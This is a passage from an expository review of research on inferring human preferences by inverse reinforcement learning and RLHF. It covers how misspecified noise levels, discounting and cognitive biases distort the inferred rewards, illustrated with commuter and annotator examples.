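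Transition probabilities cause the same problem. A bonus of 1,000 points for finding an express and a penalty of 1,000 for not finding one cancel out on average if the express runs on half of all mornings. If it runs on 51%, they add an average of 20 points to the value of going to the station.

Measuring how wrong the inferred preferences are requires a distance between reward functions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) remove shaping and other changes that never affect behaviour, then scale both reward functions to the same size before comparing them. The resulting distance is 0 if the two rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite orders. Skalse and Abate reject the ordinary distance between the reward values because it can be large even when both functions rank policies the same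 way, as when every reward is multiplied by 100. It can also be small when the rankings are opposite, if all the rewards are tiny.

By this measure, however small the mistake in the discount factor or transition probabilities, reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart as possible. But the worst cases need enormous charges and refunds. If the observer knows that no charge exceeds 10 points, the mistake in the discount factor adds only 0.1 points. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount factor can be harmless if only one event carries a reward.

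### Slightly wrong choice probabilities

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much a small error in the predicted choice probabilities can distort the inferred reward. They describe the reward by a few unknown numbers θ, which the observer estimates by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true θ and the estimate.

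Their negative result applies to any problem with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every θ, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. They state that the squared error exceeds half of the largest possible, but their proof supports only a quarter. An estimate in the middle of the range is at most half the range from the truth, so its squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. Under either bound, the error does not shrink as the model gets closer to the person's policy.

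In one example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes their preference. They prefer low settings when θ is near 0 and high settings when it is near 1. Suppose the person prefers low settings and chooses by softmax, except that settings in a tiny interval around 1 are a billion times as likely as softmax would make them. If the interval is narrow enough, the person almost never lands in it, so their policy is practically the same as softmax. But an observer who assumes softmax and sees only a single setting of 1 concludes that the person strongly prefers high settings.

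Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this case is contrived. The oddity occurs exactly where the data happen to fall. The data count as likely in their theorem only because the probability density peaks there, even though the person would hardly ever produce them.

Their positive result rules out such spikes by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. Then

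average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's policy and the model

Because of the curvature, moving θ a distance x from its best-fitting value lowers the average log-likelihood by at least (c/2)x². Replacing the true model with a slightly different one changes the log-likelihood very little, so it can't move the best-fitting value far.

How useful this bound is depends on c. For a softmax choice between two options at β = 1, with θ as the gap in reward, the curvature is the product of the two options' probabilities. If the gap is at most 1 point either way, 2/c is about 10. If the gap can be as large as 5 points, 2/c is about 300, and at 10 points it is about 44,000. The bound is therefore weak when people seldom make mistakes. It doesn't cover the half-asleep commuter at all, because the size of the gap doesn't affect their choices.

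Hong and colleagues also give a small maze in which log-concavity fails. Going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who goes up could therefore have a low θ or a high one, and a small change in the model can move the best estimate from one end of the range to the other. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* objects that nobody has shown whether log-concavity normally holds.

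For particular biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence itself, but these bounds can be too loose to be useful. In one of their mazes, with five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, a total error of 0.01 in the person's beliefs about the transition probabilities gives a bound of 750.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In three mazes, the observer inferred how much reaching a goal was worth to simulated people who underestimated their chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences gave small errors. The results were similar in the game Lunar Lander, where the observer inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

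Hong and colleagues also trained a network to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before they had flown far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the observer models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation in different proportions. The more of the human policy a model contained, the more accurately the observer located the landing pad. This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve models of people, but these models were improved by mixing in the correct policy directly. The reward in each of these experiments also had only one unknown number.

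### Why both sets of results can be true

Hong and colleagues disagree with Skalse and Abate less than their conclusions suggest, because the two papers define "small" differently. Suppose a commuter drives on 50.1% of mornings, and a slight change in the noise lowers this to 49.9%. At β = 1, the inferred advantage of driving changes from 0.004 points to −0.004. Hong and colleagues would call this error negligible. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores scale, so reversing the order of the two options counts as the largest possible error. Hong and colleagues' judgement is more sensible for a commuter who hardly cares how they travel.

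They also consider different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data pick out a single θ. A charge and refund of 1,000 points would violate this assumption because adding them leaves the likelihood unchanged. The curvature in that direction is therefore zero, and the bound is infinite. The theorem thus excludes the reward functions that cause the worst errors in Skalse and Abate's results. This exclusion is reasonable if the analyst knows everything about the reward except one or two numbers, but not if a neural network can learn almost any reward function.

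Small errors in the inferred reward can do more harm when the reward is used in a new environment. An error of 0.01 in the reward for one action hardly affects a single choice, but it adds up to 10 if a robot can repeat the action a thousand times. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters partly because they can't bound how much worse a robot would perform without knowing the new environment.

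Even a poor estimate of preferences may be good enough in a familiar environment. When Chan and colleagues estimated the preferences of the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the estimated weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A car that followed those weights in the same merging task still earned 86% of the best possible score.

Evidence from several environments can make an inferred reward safer to reuse, even if the demonstrator makes systematic errors. Villin and colleagues prove that, with enough of this evidence, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would. This holds only if some reward function close to the true one would explain the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. The behaviour of the driver who can't see past the next few steps may not meet that condition.

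## Must the noise level be known, and is it the same for everyone?

If a person has the same β in every situation and the observer has unlimited data, assuming the wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards and doesn't change the inferred order of the person's preferences. Skalse and Abate prove this for the ranking of policies, both for softmax over optimal values and for the maximum causal entropy model. The result still holds if the person's β depends on what they want, for instance because people with more at stake take more care, as long as β is the same in every state.

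In practice, observers often combine choices made at different noise levels, and then a wrong β can do real damage.

### Pooling people with different noise levels

Suppose a travel app learns from two annotators with the same tastes. One is careful (β = 2) and compares the car with the bus. The other is in a hurry (β = 0.5) and compares the train with the bus. The car and the train are both 1 point better than the bus. The careful annotator picks the better option 88% of the time and the hurried one 62%. If the app assumes β = 1 for both, it infers that the car is 2 points better than the bus and the train only 0.5 points better, even though the car and the train are equally good.

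The app can also rank the options in the wrong order. If the train is 1.5 points better than the bus, the hurried annotator prefers it 68% of the time, and the app infers a gap of 0.75 points. It then recommends the car, although the train is half a point better. More answers from the same two people would not correct this.

If both annotators judge every pair equally often, the app gets the order right, because the better option's share of the votes always rises with the gap. But the app still gets the sizes of the gaps wrong. A gap of 1 point gives the better option 75% of the votes, from which the app infers a gap of 1.1 points. A gap of 4 points gives it 94%, from which the app infers a gap of only 2.8.

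Asking two annotators the same question many times can show that one is less consistent, but not why. Suppose the log odds of choosing the car over the bus are 2 for the first annotator and 0.5 for the second, who therefore chooses the car 62% of the time. If both think the car is one point better, their β values are 2 and 0.5. But the second annotator's answers would be just as likely if they had a β of 2 and thought the car was only a quarter of a point better. An analyst who assumes equal gaps would treat the second annotator as careless, while one who assumes equal β would treat them as nearly indifferent.

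### Demonstrations, comparisons and stop buttons

The same problem arises when one person gives several kinds of feedback. Steering a robot through a task may be harder than saying which of two attempts went better. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitted β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person decides when to halt a robot. Most earlier work had used a single value, often 1, for every kind of feedback.

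They estimated β with a calibration task. They gave a simulated person four known reward functions, one at a time, each based on the colours of squares on a grid. They collected five pieces of feedback for each and picked the β that made all the feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much better policies than β = 1 and about the same results as the true β.

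Fitting β also helped with some systematic errors, improving results for simulated people who were short-sighted and for those who focused on the most intense moment of an experience, but not for optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β was similar whatever the reward function, so a value from the calibration task could be reused, but for optimists it varied. When people discounted the future very heavily, softmax matched their behaviour closely with many different reward functions, about equally well, so a good fit did not guarantee that the right one could be inferred. Ghosal and colleagues therefore warn against treating all human behaviour as softmax choice.

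β also affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. Demonstrations might seem the most informative, since the person picks one path out of all possible ones. In the simulations this was true at high β, but at low β comparisons were more informative, even when β was the same for both. A very noisy demonstrator often ends up on a path that reveals little about the reward. With a comparison, the observer can choose two options that make the answer informative.

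In one simulation, a robot chose which kind of feedback to ask for, and β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. Knowing these values was particularly important for choosing the feedback, because a robot that assumed β = 1 for all three underestimated how reliable comparisons were. In another simulation, the robot assumed too high a β for every kind of feedback, and knowing the right values mattered a great deal for interpreting the answers.

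Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations and helped especially when the robot chose what to ask for. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is very small, and the slippery controls practically guaranteed that the two kinds of feedback would differ in noise. Calibration also requires people to pursue an assigned goal, and they may be more or less careful with their own.

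### Is it better to assume too much noise or too little?

In these simulations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. The commuter example shows why. The commuter either cares only about time, which makes driving 1 point better than the train, or finds driving stressful, which makes it 1 point worse. If only time matters and β = 0.5, the commuter still takes the train more often than they drive in 28% of working weeks. After a week with three train journeys and two drives, an observer who started at even odds would be 62% sure that the commuter finds driving stressful if they knew the true β, but 99.3% sure if they assumed β = 5. At 99.3%, the observer would probably disregard other evidence, such as the commuter's own account.

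Now suppose β is really 5 and the observer assumes 0.5. The commuter will almost certainly drive all week, so the observer will be 92% sure of the right answer. Underestimating β makes the observer too hesitant, but it doesn't lead them to draw a firm conclusion from a few slips.

Ghosal and colleagues also state that if a person never errs, the true reward function is among those that best fit the data, whatever β the observer assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax formula, and the result does not hold in general. If driving is 1 point better and the commuter always drives, an observer who assumes β = 1 will find that a gap of 3 points fits the data better than the true gap of 1, because the larger gap predicts driving 95% of the time instead of 73%. The overestimate is harmless in this case, since both gaps favour the car.

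Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026). They simulated softmax agents on grids at four noise levels, from random to optimal, and inferred each agent's rewards under all four assumptions about β. They used 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and repeated each test 30 times. The score was the difference between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learned policy assigned to the best action. With few demonstrations, assuming a noisier agent than the real one gave the best results. A low β gives more weight to the observer's prior beliefs, which is sensible when the observer has seen only a few actions. Overall, slightly underestimating β also seemed better than overestimating it, but four noise levels are too few to show how large the underestimate should be.

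This advice depends on the prior keeping the inferred rewards at a plausible size. If there is enough data to outweigh the prior, an observer who assumes half the true β will infer reward differences twice as large as the real ones. That would mislead them if they need to know whether a given toll will change the commuter's mind.

### Noise that varies with the situation

One person can also be noisier in some situations than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function of the state, β(s), so that

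P(trajectory) is proportional to exp(the sum of β(s) × R(s) over the states it visits)

Suppose a commuter has β = 2 in the morning but only 0.5 in the evening, when they are tired. Driving is 1 point better than the train in the morning and 1.5 points better in the evening. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers that driving is 2 points better in the morning and 0.75 points better in the evening. The observer correctly concludes that the commuter prefers to drive both ways, because driving is the more likely choice each time. But if the commuter can have the car for only one of the two journeys, the observer will wrongly offer it in the morning.

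Lerner acknowledges that an analyst can't separate β(s) from the reward using one person's choices, because only the product of the two affects behaviour. Lerner proposes observing several people who share a goal but make mistakes in different places. Adding people is not enough, because doubling the reward in one state and halving everybody's β there would leave all of their behaviour unchanged. The analyst also has to restrict how β and the reward can vary, for instance by assuming, as Lerner does, that each is a weighted sum of a few features of the state.

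The evidence for this approach is still limited. Lerner recovered the correct β and reward parameters from simulated behaviour in a small grid, but did not run the planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked.

### Lowering β for suspicious answers

In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every bank teller who is active in the movement is a bank teller. A language model trained on such judgements would learn the same mistake.

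Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β for individual answers that look biased. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The β for that choice is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, β is 0.98 if D is 0.1 and 0.02 if D is 0.9.

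On any question, the fitted reward favours the answer whose votes have the larger total β. Three votes for the biased answer, at about 0.02 each, therefore count for less than one vote for the other answer at 0.98. With a fixed β, three votes always outweigh one.

Horter and colleagues tested this on a dataset of about 29,000 questions, each with a biased and an unbiased answer, covering 29 types of bias. They simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased answer, fitted a reward model to their choices, and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the trained model gave the unbiased answer, compared with 42.4% of the time before training.

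| Votes for the biased answer per vote for the unbiased one | Fixed β = 1 | β adjusted for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased votes outnumbered the others three to one, fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1, and so did random values.

The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. For the 21 types it recognised more than 85% of the time, the adjustment raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used some questions with known answers to choose θ and k and to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong. All the annotators were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect bias in real people's answers.

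Once β depends on which answer the annotator gave, it is a weight for how much each answer should count, not a noise level in the usual sense. Suppose the unbiased answer is 1 point better than the biased one. The softmax formula gives the unbiased answer a probability of 73% using its β of 0.98, and the biased answer a probability of 50% using its β of 0.02. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be predictions of what the annotator will do.

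### People who are still learning

People's choices also change as they gain experience. Suppose a commuter with β = 1 moves to a new city, where driving is worth 2 and the train 1. For the first 20 mornings they wrongly believe that the train is worth 3, and after that they know the truth. They drive on 27% of mornings at first and 73% later. An observer who pools all the mornings and assumes that the commuter always knew the true values estimates after 20 mornings that driving is 1 point worse than the train. The estimate changes to 0.57 points better after 100 mornings and 0.95 points better after 1,000. It approaches the true difference of 1 point because the first 20 mornings become a smaller share of the record.

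*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* generalises this example to learners whose reward estimates approach the truth and who choose by softmax with a known, constant β. The observer records how often the learner has taken each action and infers the rewards from the logarithms of these frequencies. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to that square root. The guarantee is weaker when the learner rarely takes some actions. In problems with several states, the observer can recover the action values in the same way, up to a constant in each state.

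The observer can learn much less from a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks to zero. Such a learner may drive every morning from the first day. As with an optimal commuter, this shows only that driving is at least as good as the train, so the observer's error in estimating the gap between their values may never shrink. The observer can still easily find a good action by copying the learner's last choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from copying is at most 1 point more than the learner's.

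The negative result describes the worst case. Many learners try every option a few times, and how quickly they abandon one is a clue to how bad it is. The observer would have to know how the person explores to use that clue.

A softmax learner with a constant β reveals more because it never stops making mistakes. To become no-regret, it would need a β that keeps rising, and it would then choose the worse option too rarely for an observer to measure the gap. If β rises at an unknown rate, the observer again has to pool choices made at different noise levels. These results are theorems about idealised learners, and nobody has yet tested them on people.

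### Who decides what counts as noise?

An observer who can set a different β for each choice can dismiss any choice that doesn't fit. Suppose a commuter usually drives but takes the train on four Fridays out of five. An observer convinced that driving is better could decide what the commuter values by setting β close to 0 on Fridays, so that those train journeys hardly affect the inferred reward.

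This is a serious objection, but it applies less to a β that has to predict behaviour. Even at its noisiest setting, β = 0, softmax predicts only a coin toss. A commuter with an 80% chance of taking the train each Friday is 47 times as likely to take it on 16 of 20 Fridays as one who tosses a coin. The Friday journeys must therefore come from a preference or a systematic error rather than noise.

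The biased answers in the main experiment by Horter and colleagues fail the same test, because the simulated annotators choose them 75% of the time. The low β reflects a judgement that these answers are mistaken. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret answers only where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence in Linda's case, where probability theory settles the question. They also list a strong dislike of losses and a preference for immediate rewards among the biases that can distort feedback. Their defence is weaker for these, because some people would consider them part of what they want.

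Using one β for everybody also biases the results. In the travel app, it made the hurried annotator's preferences look weaker than they were, so those preferences had less influence over the recommendations.

Setting β according to the circumstances of a choice, without looking at which option the person chose, limits the observer's discretion. Ghosal and colleagues do this when they calibrate β for demonstrations before seeing them. But a β of this kind gives every answer to the same question equal weight, so it can't overturn a mistake that most annotators make. Horter and colleagues rejected a β that depends only on the question because it would also discount the answers of people who had avoided the bias. To correct a common mistake, someone has to judge which answer is wrong. To help check that judgement, the developers could explain the Linda problem to the annotators and ask whether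 they want to change their answers.
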